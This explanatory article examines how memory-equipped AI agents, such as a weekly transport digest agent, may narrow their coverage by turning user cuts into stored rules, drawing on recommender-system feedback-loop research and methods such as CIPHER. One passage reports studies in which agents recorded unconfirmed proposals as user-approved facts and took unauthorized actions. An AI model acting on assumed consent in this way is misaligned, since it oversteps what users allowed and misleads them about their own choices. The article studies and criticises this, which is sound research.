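# How agents with persistent memory can narrow their scope by learning from user edits

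## Agents that are edited between runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or a mail connector, and delivers a result to a user. Many agents repeat the same job, such as writing a briefing each morning or a competitor report each Friday. A run is one complete execution of that job, ending in a draft that the user may edit. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one run to the next, so developers give the agent persistent memory, which is information stored outside the model and included in later prompts. If a user deletes stock prices from the briefing on Monday and again on Tuesday, an agent with memory can leave them out on Wednesday. People build agents this way because it saves the user work.

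Such an agent may also learn to leave out too much. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone, learn from how people react to earlier picks. Researchers have found that these systems can narrow what they show, favour what is already popular and lose track of changing tastes. An agent learns from edits in a similar way, but it works for one person, gets very few reactions and stores its conclusions as sentences, so the recommender findings may not carry over.

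### One run, step by step

In an invented example, an agent writes a weekly digest for an analyst at a city transport authority. Each Monday it searches news sites, journals and council papers and finds new items on 30 subjects, including bus fares, cycle lanes, parking, ticketing software and rail freight. These items form the candidate pool, which is everything the agent could include that week. The digest has room for ten, so the agent selects ten items, writes a paragraph on each and delivers the draft. The agent surfaces an item by putting it in the draft, where the analyst can react to it. The analyst never learns what else was in the pool. The analyst usually cuts two or three items and leaves the rest unchanged, and the digest goes out to colleagues. The agent then compares its draft with the edited version, saves a note about the difference to memory, and reads the note the following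 Monday before it selects again.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, write the memory part of this cycle in three expressions:

M = W(H)

r = R(M, q)

y ∼ π(· | q, r)

H is the history of interactions between the user and the agent, W is the process that writes to memory, and M is the resulting memory. For each new request q, the retrieval step R selects r, the memory entries that seem relevant. The language model π produces the output y. The sign ∼ means that the model draws y at random from possible outputs, and the upright bar means "given". In the digest, H is the series of past drafts and edited versions, and q is the standing instruction together with the week's candidate pool. H does not appear in the last line. The model writes the draft from q and r alone, so it cannot recover anything that W dropped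 or garbled.

The three expressions don't specify how H grows. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) does. In each round the agent receives a context and produces a draft y, the user turns it into an edited version y′, and the agent can learn from the pair. If the user changes nothing, y′ = y. Gao and colleagues measure the user's effort as an edit distance, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get from y to y′. The agent's goal is to keep the sum of these distances low over all rounds. This goal is sensible, but it overlooks subjects that the analyst would have liked but never saw, which add nothing to the sum unless the analyst writes them in.

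That step completes a feedback loop, in which past cuts determine what the agent surfaces, and what it surfaces determines which cuts are possible. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) uses the same term for agent memory in general, where the agent's decisions determine what goes into memory, and the contents of memory shape later decisions. Du warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps.

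Some designs keep the raw edit log, the record of drafts and edited versions, in memory. In others, the agent summarizes the log as stored preferences, which are statements about what the user wants, such as "Leave out parking." Gao and colleagues store preferences, partly because a user can read and correct them. A misread preference is a stored preference that gives the wrong reason for an edit or applies the edit too widely.

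### What an edit gives away

An edit is any change the user makes to the draft, and an agent can learn much more from some edits than from others. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons use drafts from a language model to answer patients' questions about cataract surgery. One patient asked whether a needle goes into the eye, and the draft wrongly answered no. One surgeon rewrote the sentence to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another, whose interface took instructions instead of direct changes, asked the model to remove the first sentence. An agent could learn from the rewrite that the claim was wrong and what the correct answer is. It could learn from the removal that a surgeon did not want the sentence there, perhaps because it was false, alarming or superfluous.

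A cut is an edit that removes an item or passage and gives no reason. Cuts are common. The surgeons directly edited only 34 of 144 drafts, and in those Sharma and colleagues counted 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions. Many of the deletions removed detail that was correct but unnecessary. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people new to writing audio description for videos, likewise found that deletions overwhelmingly targeted redundant content. Neither study concerns a digest, but if the analyst behaves at all like these people, the most natural reading of a cut, that the analyst has no interest in the subject, will often be wrong. The analyst may have cut the parking story, for example, because they had already read it on Friday.

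Only additions bring in something the draft did not contain, so they are valuable to an agent whose main risk is leaving things out. But some additions use information the agent never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined clinicians' edits to machine-drafted medical notes from 30,000 patient encounters. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit with no support in the information the model had. A clinician might add something the patient said in an unrecorded conversation. A model trained to reproduce such additions may learn to make things up. The digest has a milder version of this problem. If the analyst adds a story heard in a meeting, the agent could not have found it, and the edit may teach it nothing about where to look.

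Jeong and colleagues also define a useful unit, the atomic edit, which is the smallest change in the text that comes from a single intent. If the analyst deletes three items on one Monday, that could be three atomic edits, one for each unwanted subject, or a single one, because the digest was too long. The edited text would be identical in both cases. Jeong and colleagues had a language model infer the intent behind each change, and a digest agent would have to make similar inferences from less information.

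Users may leave text unchanged without approving of it. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) call this an empty edit and assign it a cost of zero. One surgeon in the study by Sharma and colleagues left in the advice to wait a week before washing one's hair because the draft was "not completely wrong", although the surgeon's own advice was two weeks. Similarly, the analyst may have left some of the seven items in the digest because deleting them was not worth the effort.

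An agent can record a user's edits without guessing the reasons for them. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that plans outreach by email, in which a language model records what the user deleted or added and at what stage of the work, in a format with no field for a reason. Even so, the example in the prompt comes close to a rule about faculty members, because it notes that the user removed two people from a plan and kept others, "who are both faculty members".

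### A "not interested" click, and where the likeness ends

Cutting an item from a draft resembles pressing the "not interested" button on a video site. Both are negative and unexplained, and both are what learning theorists call one-sided feedback, which arrives only for items that the system surfaced. Product designers can distinguish some of the reasons for a cut by offering separate commands. In Daily Brief, a morning digest in Google's Gemini app, users can choose "Mark complete", "Dismiss", "Helpful" or "Not helpful". An analyst who removes a parking item because the matter is settled would choose a different command there from one who removes it out of boredom. If they edited the digest as text, the two deletions would look the same.

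A recommender with millions of users can compare one person's odd click with many other people's reactions to the same item. The digest agent gets feedback from only one analyst, once a week. If the digest rotated evenly through the 30 subjects, each would appear about 17 times a year. Three cuts a week would add up to 156 a year, or about five per subject. Gao and colleagues ran their experiments with a simulated user for 200 rounds, which would take almost four years at one digest a week. Misra and colleagues point out that a live user may provide too few rounds for full fine-tuning, which retrains the model itself. The digest agent, like the system of Gao and colleagues, therefore leaves the model unchanged and stores what it learns in memory.

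A recommender typically stores numbers, and one click changes a number slightly. A written instruction such as "Leave out parking" can take full effect in the next run after the analyst makes a single cut. How much it excludes depends on how the model interprets it. For example, a court ruling on disabled parking bays might count as parking or as accessibility. However, the analyst can open the memory, see the instruction and delete it, which is hard to do with a recommender's numbers.

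The model itself can also make a digest repetitive. Tan and colleagues chose open-ended questions that had drawn varied answers in a trial, then put each one ten times to six models with no memory. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would get something worthwhile from the other. The models averaged between 2.3 and 3.7 different answers in ten attempts. These figures do not transfer directly to a digest agent, which chooses from a pool instead of answering from its own knowledge, but they suggest that memory is not to blame for every repetitive digest. To separate the two causes, an auditor needs a memory-off run, which repeats the same task with the same candidate pool but withholds the stored preferences.

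### ChatGPT Pulse and its successors

OpenAI sold a product close to this design for about nine months. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (25 September 2025) announced a preview for Pro subscribers. Each night ChatGPT did research based on its memory of the user, past chats and feedback, and in the morning it delivered the results as cards. Users could give a card a thumbs up or down, or tap "curate" to ask for something specific the next day. OpenAI conceded that some suggestions would miss, such as tips for a project the user had already finished.

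OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Pulse* lists five signals used to choose topics: ChatGPT's memories of the user, reactions to cards, requests made through "curate", connected apps such as Gmail, and news and trends. The news signal included material adjacent to what the user had already explored, with the goal to "balance personalization with discovery". So OpenAI had seen the risk of a digest that only repeats familiar topics, though the article does not give the share of cards that went to discovery. Users could also view and delete their feedback history, which gave them a real but imprecise way to undo a careless thumbs down. The memories remained as a separate signal.

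SQ Magazine reported that OpenAI announced the end of Pulse in June 2026, when it launched a new page for scheduled tasks, which are prompts that ChatGPT runs at set times. OpenAI explained that proactive features had been most useful when they were personalized, action-oriented and steerable. Discovery had been an aim of Pulse, but it now depends on whether users ask for it in their own instructions. The prompt suggested to former Pulse users in the help article requests daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails, but nothing new. A longer prompt from a member of the ChatGPT team, which a user posted in the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, does request "one adjacent discovery", but as the last of five priorities for a briefing of four to six items.

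All three big assistants now offer this kind of recurring work. Scheduled tasks reached free ChatGPT accounts in August 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*). Free users can run a task once a day and paying users up to once an hour. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* notes that tasks which monitor something for changes can use information from previous runs. ChatGPT's memory also changed in 2026, and a background process now compiles it from many conversations. Users can correct a summary of this memory and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up (OpenAI, *Dreaming*). OpenAI says it made the change partly because older saved memories tended to go stale.

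Anthropic's assistant Claude runs daily briefings, weekly reports and recurring research for paying users. Each run is a separate session, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. Claude's memory is a list of short files, sorted by topic, that the user can read, edit or delete. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a correction in one file takes effect in every later conversation. A mistake presumably does too. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it, so an auditor may find a stored preference after the evidence for it is gone. It also states that in company accounts, the system keeps no log of individual members' changes to their memories.

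Google's Daily Brief requires the user to turn memory on, and Google has been extending it to Americans without a subscription since September 2026 (Android Authority, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*, 2026). Google's *Daily Brief* says that the next brief will adapt immediately to feedback, which suggests that a single reaction can be enough. Ignoring an item seems to have much less effect. A reviewer for Android Authority complained of constant reminders about emails they were ignoring on purpose.

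In all of these products, the documented ways to give feedback are buttons, typed requests and conversation. In research systems such as *DoubleAgents* and those of Gao and colleagues, the agent compares its draft with the user's edited copy, and developers can build this comparison into their own agents. For now, most evidence about how a user's cuts affect an agent has to come from experiments.

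### Three patterns to test for

Narrowing occurs when the range of what the agent surfaces shrinks over runs by more than the user wants. Suppose the digest covered all 30 subjects in its first months and now covers 14, but the analyst would want 20 if asked. The agent was right to drop ten subjects, but dropping the other six is narrowing. The edit log alone is not enough to identify those six.

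Popularity bias is the tendency to show what is already common or widely liked more often than its value to the user warrants. When the agent drops a subject from the digest, another has to take its place. If the replacement is electric cars, because the press covers them constantly, and the analyst's own project on dial-a-ride buses goes unmentioned, the digest has become more generic even though the agent's memory of the analyst has grown.

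Preference drift is change over time in what the user wants, whether or not the system caused it. The analyst cuts items on lifts and ramps throughout January, and the agent stores a rule against them. In April the analyst moves to the accessibility team, but the rule, which was correct when the agent wrote it, is still in memory.

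## What recommender research found about narrowing

Narrowing is often called the filter bubble, a term Eli Pariser introduced in 2011. Researchers have since shown in models and simulations that feedback between a recommender and its user can confine both to a small part of the catalogue. On real platforms, they have mostly found milder narrowing, and sometimes broadening.

### When clicks change what people like

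Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item a at step t with a number, μₜ(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can be a single video or a whole category. At each step the recommender shows a few items and the user clicks on some of them. In the simulation, the interest in each of these items then changes by a small amount δ(a):

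μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) after a click

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) after no click

Interest in everything else stays the same. The probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0 and about 73% when μ is 1. At μ = 1, interest rises by δ 73% of the time and falls by δ 27% of the time, an average gain of 0.46δ. If δ is positive, interest tends to rise for items the user already likes and fall for items the user dislikes.

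Jiang and colleagues call this process degenerate if interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. To measure the distance, they square the change in each interest, add up the squares and take the square root, which they write as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖₂. The process is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖₂ = ∞ as t → ∞.

In words, the distance will at some point exceed any given limit, though it may shrink again afterwards. The process is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

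lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖₂ = ∞ as t → ∞,

which means that the distance eventually passes any given limit and stays beyond it.

Weak degeneracy requires only that the recommender keeps showing an item forever, and that a high interest always has some chance of rising further and a low one some chance of falling further. Even an interest that usually drifts back to the middle will degenerate in this sense, because a long enough run of chance steps in one direction will eventually carry it past any limit. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size and that, far from the middle, the average step leads outwards by at least a fixed amount. Both theorems concern infinite time, but a weekly digest runs only 52 times a year, so how fast interests degenerate matters more here than whether they eventually do.

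To compare speeds, Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 steps, with five items on display at each step. They drew the starting interests at random between −1 and 1, and each δ between −0.01 and 0.01. Where δ is negative, a click lowers the interest, as when someone tires of a song. They tried five algorithms:

- Optimal Oracle has access to every δ and shows the five items with the highest.
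- Oracle has access to the user's current interests and shows the top five.
- Thompson sampling has to learn from clicks. It draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) also learns from clicks, but it tries every new item first and then gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown.
- Random picks five items blindly.

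Interests moved away from their starting points fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Every algorithm except Random soon selected only the five items that clicks reinforced most. Better knowledge of the user therefore made narrowing faster. But the model does not include what the user would want on reflection, so it cannot be used to tell whether a user is stuck in a habit or happy with a new interest.

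A little randomness made Oracle worse. Without it, Oracle keeps showing the items that happened to rank highest at the start, even if their δ is small. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the ranking, Oracle occasionally showed items with a larger δ, which could then climb to the top and stay there. Larger errors slowed the narrowing again. In the digest, the user might like a single trial item on e-scooters so much that e-scooters become a permanent topic, so the agent has to keep exploring after its first success.

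New items help because a recommender with a fixed pool must show at least one item again and again forever. If the pool grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, the recommender can limit how often it shows each item, so interest in any one item has no time to become extreme. In the simulation, Random and UCB stopped degenerating even when the pool grew more slowly than that, and Thompson sampling stopped when five new items arrived per step. The two oracles degenerated regardless. New stories each week may not protect a news digest in the same way, because a rule such as "Leave out parking" applies to a subject, and the analyst's list of subjects stays at 30.

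### How popular items gain ground

In most catalogues, a few items attract a large share of the clicks or purchases. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this skew natural bias. It exists before any recommender learns from the data, and the recommender can then add to it.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, show how the added bias grows. Let P be the average popularity of the items in the data, |D| the number of interactions in the data, K the number of new interactions that come from recommendations, and θ the amount by which recommended items are more popular than P. After one round, the average is

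P′ ≈ P + Kθ/(|D| + K).

For example, if 900 interactions have an average popularity of 200 and recommendations add 100 more with an average popularity of 250, the new average is 205, and the next round of training starts from there. The formula assumes that the recommender already favours popular items, so it explains how the bias spreads but not where it comes from. Mansoury and colleagues also simulated 20 rounds on a million film ratings. The average popularity of the recommendations rose with all three algorithms they tested.

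Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, ran a more realistic simulation based on Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month for 24 simulated months and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if one item accounts for all sales. With the Amazon data and a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient was 0.71 when users never followed recommendations and 0.95 when they always did. Coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. The effect was much weaker in the Last.fm data, where a recommender called ItemKNN moved some listening towards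 niche artists.

Individual users who followed recommendations more often generally ended the 24 months with a more even mix of purchases or music than those who followed them less. But everyone's mix became less even over that period. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in diversity is an illusion and that the feedback loop narrows consumption. The claim about the feedback loop seems too strong, because they report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where recommendations play no part in what users choose. The simulated users have habits of their own, since 40% of the items they consider independently are ones they have often chosen before. An auditor who only compared this month's digest with last year's could similarly blame the agent's memory for a change that would have happened anyway.

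The digest agent has one user and is not retrained, so popularity cannot build up in the same way, but electric cars could still take the place of a dropped subject.

### Changes in taste and changes in the record

It is harder to establish that a recommender changes what people want than that it changes what they see. Jiang and colleagues separate natural from induced change in a simplified model without chance:

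μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here b is the change in interest at each step that would happen without the recommender, and k is the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose an interest starts at 1. With b = 0.1 and k = 0, it reaches 3 after 20 steps without any influence from the recommender. With b = 0 and k = 0.1, each showing strengthens the interest by a tenth, and it reaches 6.7 after 20 showings. If k is slightly negative, the interest settles at −b/k instead of growing without limit.

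Researchers cannot observe μ directly, and the data they can observe may mislead them. In the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, the mix of film genres in users' profiles moved further from its starting point as the rounds went on. They stress that the system's record of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The digest agent could make the same kind of error. If it stops including accessibility items after two cuts, its memory will imply that the analyst does not care about accessibility, when the analyst may care as much as before.

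Even a complete history of someone's choices doesn't show what caused them. A person who watches crime dramas every week may always have liked them, or may have picked up the habit from earlier recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to work by the economist James Heckman in 1981.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to choose their next video from a list that mostly shared the slant of the last one, and others to choose from a balanced list. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their opinions about gun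 control or the minimum wage. This is evidence against quick persuasion, but each session lasted at most half an hour, so it doesn't rule out effects from a digest that arrives every week for years.

### What happened on real platforms

According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that the films recommended by MovieLens, a film-rating site, and the films people engaged with there both became less diverse over time. Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether people's interests might narrow without a recommender. A year later, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic separately measured the effects of people's own choices and the algorithm on Facebook, and found that people's choices contributed more to echo chambers. Liu and colleagues describe later studies of YouTube with similar results. For example, people who watched extreme videos tended to be subscribers to the channels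 that made them.

If people's own choices cause most of the narrowing, a digest agent that treats every choice as an instruction will make it worse. On Facebook, a user who ignores a post has little effect on what friends post the next day. In the digest, the agent turns the analyst's cuts into rules for the next selection.

Recent studies of live services found that personalization can increase variety. Zielnicki and colleagues modelled the viewing of two million Netflix users, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomized experiment. They estimate that switching to recommending only the most popular titles would reduce viewing by 12%, and switching to an older personalized algorithm would reduce it by 4%. Both changes would also make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16% and add hardly any diversity. Five of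 the six authors worked at Netflix, which has an interest in this result, but they also found that users' existing tastes mattered more than the recommender. They compared how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Existing taste explained 51.3% of the difference, choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect explained 41.9%, and the effect that a recommendation has on anyone explained only 6.8%.

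*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomized test at Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper. For some readers, a personalized algorithm determined 20% of the score that ranked articles on the website. These readers clicked more, read a wider variety of articles and concentrated less on the most popular ones.

In both studies, the personalized selection led to more variety than a shared one, such as a list of the most popular titles or a common front page. People naturally read more widely when they stop all getting the same articles. The alternative to a digest agent with memory, however, is the same agent without memory, which already selects for the analyst's 30 subjects. A month is also too short to show whether the extra variety would last. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders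 and polarization, concludes that the evidence fits narrower exposure better than total enclosure.

### What a "not interested" click does

Two experiments on YouTube found very different effects of negative feedback. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or antitheism. Some then clicked "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage. On average, this removed 88% of the topic's recommendations there. Recommendations from channels the accounts had never marked also became rare, so YouTube had generalized from single videos to something like a topic.

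Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, got a much lower number with real people. *Meager and inadequate* describes Mozilla's browser extension, whose "Stop Recommending" button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none for a control group. According to Engadget, "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and the most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%.

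The difference may come from what else the users did. The automated accounts only rejected one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers continued to use YouTube normally. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that some volunteers may have gone on watching the kind of video they had rejected. A digest agent that learns only from cuts is like YouTube with the automated accounts, because nothing counteracts the negative feedback. The agent also gets negative feedback more often. Even with Mozilla's convenient button, volunteers gave feedback only about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched. The analyst cuts two or three items out of ten, which is about three times that rate.

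In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can reverse their feedback on TikTok. They trained accounts to like a topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could give accounts with the same history different feedback. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts that had skipped the topic or marked it "Not interested" later watched it whenever it came up. The topic came back significantly in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, but in only five after "Not interested".

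Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, because a user may be trying to avoid gambling videos. The same effect would help an analyst who has moved to the accessibility team. The accounts could reverse their feedback only because TikTok still occasionally showed them videos on the topic. If a stored preference excludes a subject completely, the analyst has nothing to react to.

Current online shopping systems typically remove disliked items for good, so they receive no later feedback on those items, according to *CoNRec*, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Many platforms also block whole categories, which Chen and colleagues consider excessive. A shopper who dislikes bulky shoes may still want other shoes.

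In data from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, only 7% of users' next dislikes fell into the category they disliked most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the filtering, which removes what users dislike most and leaves them only other things to reject. A digest agent might face a worse version of this problem. If the analyst cuts two or three items every week to keep the digest short, and the agent turns each cut into a rule, the analyst will next have to cut subjects they used to keep.

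People also click "Not interested" for reasons unrelated to the topic. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their feeds, used it on advertisements and poorly made posts as well as on posts that did not interest them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that platforms have found such feedback helpful for identifying low-quality content. Skipping is even more ambiguous. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) reports that the short videos people skip belong to much the same categories as the ones they like. A recommender that treats a skip as a plain rejection therefore works badly.

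The research is less clear on whether negative feedback narrows a whole feed. In simulations for *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), negative reactions significantly reduced the diversity of recommendations, which then levelled off. But one participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* observed that giving negative feedback on many similar posts could bring up more niche content and make the feed more diverse. Both outcomes are plausible, since the effect depends on what the system recommends in place of the rejected items.

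### Conditions to check in an agent

In *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) work out when a feedback loop permanently narrows what a user is recommended. They assume that a recommender only suggests items from the groups represented in the user's last m items. If the user chooses only recommended items, a group that drops out of the last m can never return, and eventually only one group remains. If the user sometimes chooses independently, every group can return, but this takes longer the more the user relies on recommendations.

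Together with the other findings, this suggests seven questions to ask about an agent:

1. Is the feedback one-sided? In the digest it is, unless the analyst writes in a missing story. The log of drafts also doesn't reveal which items the analyst read. News recommenders have a similar gap, since clicks are an incomplete measure of attention, as *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) notes.

2. Do the user's independent choices reach the agent? The analyst reads newspapers and talks to colleagues, which protects the analyst from a filter bubble. It helps the agent only if the analyst adds what they found to the digest or tells the agent about it.

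3. How far does one reaction spread? YouTube generalized after repeated clicks on the same topic, whereas a single cut can be enough for an agent.

4. Do excluded subjects still appear occasionally? On TikTok they did, and some accounts got their topic back. An agent that follows "Leave out parking" to the letter will never surface parking again.

5. Does the pool grow at the level at which the agent stores its rules? New stories arrive every week, but new subjects rarely do. A rule about one story soon becomes irrelevant, while a rule about a subject can apply for years.

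6. What fills the gap after a cut? If the agent picks a subject that it has rarely surfaced instead of a popular one, cuts could even make the digest more varied.

7. Does the selection change what the user wants? The experiments on the YouTube-like site found no such effect on political opinions in the short term, and Jiang and colleagues assume it in their model. A digest can narrow without it. The analyst's interests may stay exactly the same while the agent's record of them shrinks.

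## Turning a cut into a stored preference

The agent's record of the analyst consists of sentences it wrote itself. In 2024, Gao and colleagues published CIPHER, the first well-known method for deriving such sentences from edits. They tested it on writing style, not the choice of subjects, but its steps show where a misread preference can enter an agent's memory.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER keeps a list of entries, each of which pairs a past context with a preference. In every round it goes through six steps:

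1. It converts the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the k past entries with the most similar vectors. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. If k is greater than 1, a language model merges the k preferences into one short phrase, f.
3. The agent writes a draft y from the context and f.
4. The user turns y into y′, and CIPHER calculates the edit distance between them.
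5. If the distance exceeds a threshold δ, a language model compares the two versions and infers a preference that explains the edits. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps f.
6. CIPHER saves the context and the preference from step 5 as a new entry.

The preference the model infers depends much on the prompts. In step 5, the model has to name the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting", so if the analyst had deleted a parking item, it would probably answer "concise". A developer who wants the digest agent to learn preferences about subjects has to change the question, and the model will then tend to attribute every cut to the item's subject.

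The prompt in step 2 describes the retrieved preferences as "successfully being used" for similar documents. But CIPHER has never tested a preference it has just inferred from a large edit, so the merge treats that guess the same as a preference that has already led to good drafts.

### Fewer edits, but not always for the right reason

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarizing documents from five kinds of source and writing emails from four kinds of notes. GPT-4 served as both the agent and the user. The simulated user had a fixed, hidden preference for how the agent should write up each kind of source. For example, the preference was for brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for young children for news articles. The agent was not told which kind of source it was working on. In each of 200 rounds, the simulated user judged whether the draft satisfied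 the preference and rewrote the draft only if it did not.

The table gives the total edit distance in tokens over 200 rounds, averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
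| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The two methods that used one preference for everything helped with emails but were worse than learning nothing for summaries. Gao and colleagues suggest that a preference pushes the agent further in one direction than it would otherwise go, so the user has more to undo when the direction is wrong. A digest agent that applies a rule too widely could cause extra work in the same way, though the analyst would only notice if the result were visible in the draft.

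The fall in edits does not show that CIPHER understood the user. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to the preferences for other sources. In the version that did best on emails, this was true in only 36% of rounds, compared with 25% for random guessing. Only about 26% of the past emails CIPHER retrieved were of the same kind as the new one, which is also close to chance. CIPHER probably succeeded anyway because the simulated user wanted several kinds of email to be short and clear, so a preference from the wrong kind still helped.

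Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) later examined this weakness directly in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. They gave agents every possible subset of the true preferences in the same benchmark, Gao and colleagues' PRELUDE, and found a correlation of only −0.43 between how accurate the preferences were and how much editing the drafts needed. Even with identical preferences, the edit distance varied substantially from draft to draft. An operator therefore can't conclude from a decline in the analyst's edits that the stored preferences are right.

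Gao and colleagues found that most of CIPHER's failures on summaries came from the inference in step 5. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences, although it picked up related words such as "concise". The merge in step 2 tended to make preferences more general. If some entries mentioned a second-person narrative and others just a narrative, the merged phrase often left out "second-person". In a digest, the same tendency could turn "Leave out parking fines" into "Leave out parking".

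Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 drafts. They changed 211 tokens on average in CIPHER's drafts and 98 in drafts based on the true preference. But each person applied a preference they were given rather than their own. The simulated user was even more predictable, because its hidden preference was the reason for every edit and outside events, such as recent news, never were.

### When silence counts as approval

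If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the preference it has just used as if the user had confirmed it. Gao and colleagues did this because a model that has to explain edits when there are none will wrongly answer that the user has no preference. This is sensible for style, since leaving a bulleted draft unchanged is some evidence that the user likes bullet points.

Saving a rule again after each unedited draft makes no sense when the rule excludes something. A draft without parking items gives the analyst nothing about parking to react to, yet each Monday without edits would add another copy of "Leave out parking" to memory. CIPHER also wrongly counts a deletion as approval of the draft when the analyst deletes only one item and its length is below the threshold δ.

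Newer systems make a similar mistake in conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built pairs of simulated histories in which an assistant makes a proposal, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one history the user accepts, and in the other they move on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. They tested four memory systems with four language models, and no combination got both cases right in more than 23% of pairs. Models given the full conversation history got both right in at most 14% of pairs.

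They also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Between 86% and 100% of the unanswered proposals that remained in memory were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. An inferred preference is much like one of these proposals, because the agent came up with it and the user may never have seen it.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem with a ledger that lists who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. The agent checks the ledger before it takes an action with consequences. With one of the memory systems, unauthorized actions fell from 30% to 9% for a DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model. The digest agent's ledger would show that the agent proposed "Leave out parking" based on one cut, and that the analyst has not accepted it.

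### Six reasons to cut an item

A developer can't fix the inference in step 5 just by using a better model, because the reason for a cut is often not in the text. The analyst might have removed a parking item for any of these reasons:

| Reason for the cut | What the analyst wants next Monday |
|---|---|
| Subject: parking does not interest them | No parking items |
| Length: the paragraph was too long | The same kind of news in two sentences |
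| Duplication: they had already read the story | Parking news they have not seen |
| Timing: the council vote it announced was over | Earlier notice of votes |
| Quality: the source was unreliable | Parking news from a better source |
| Space: the digest had to fit on one page | Parking news when there is room |

"Leave out parking" is right only in the first case. In the other five, the rule removes something the analyst wants.

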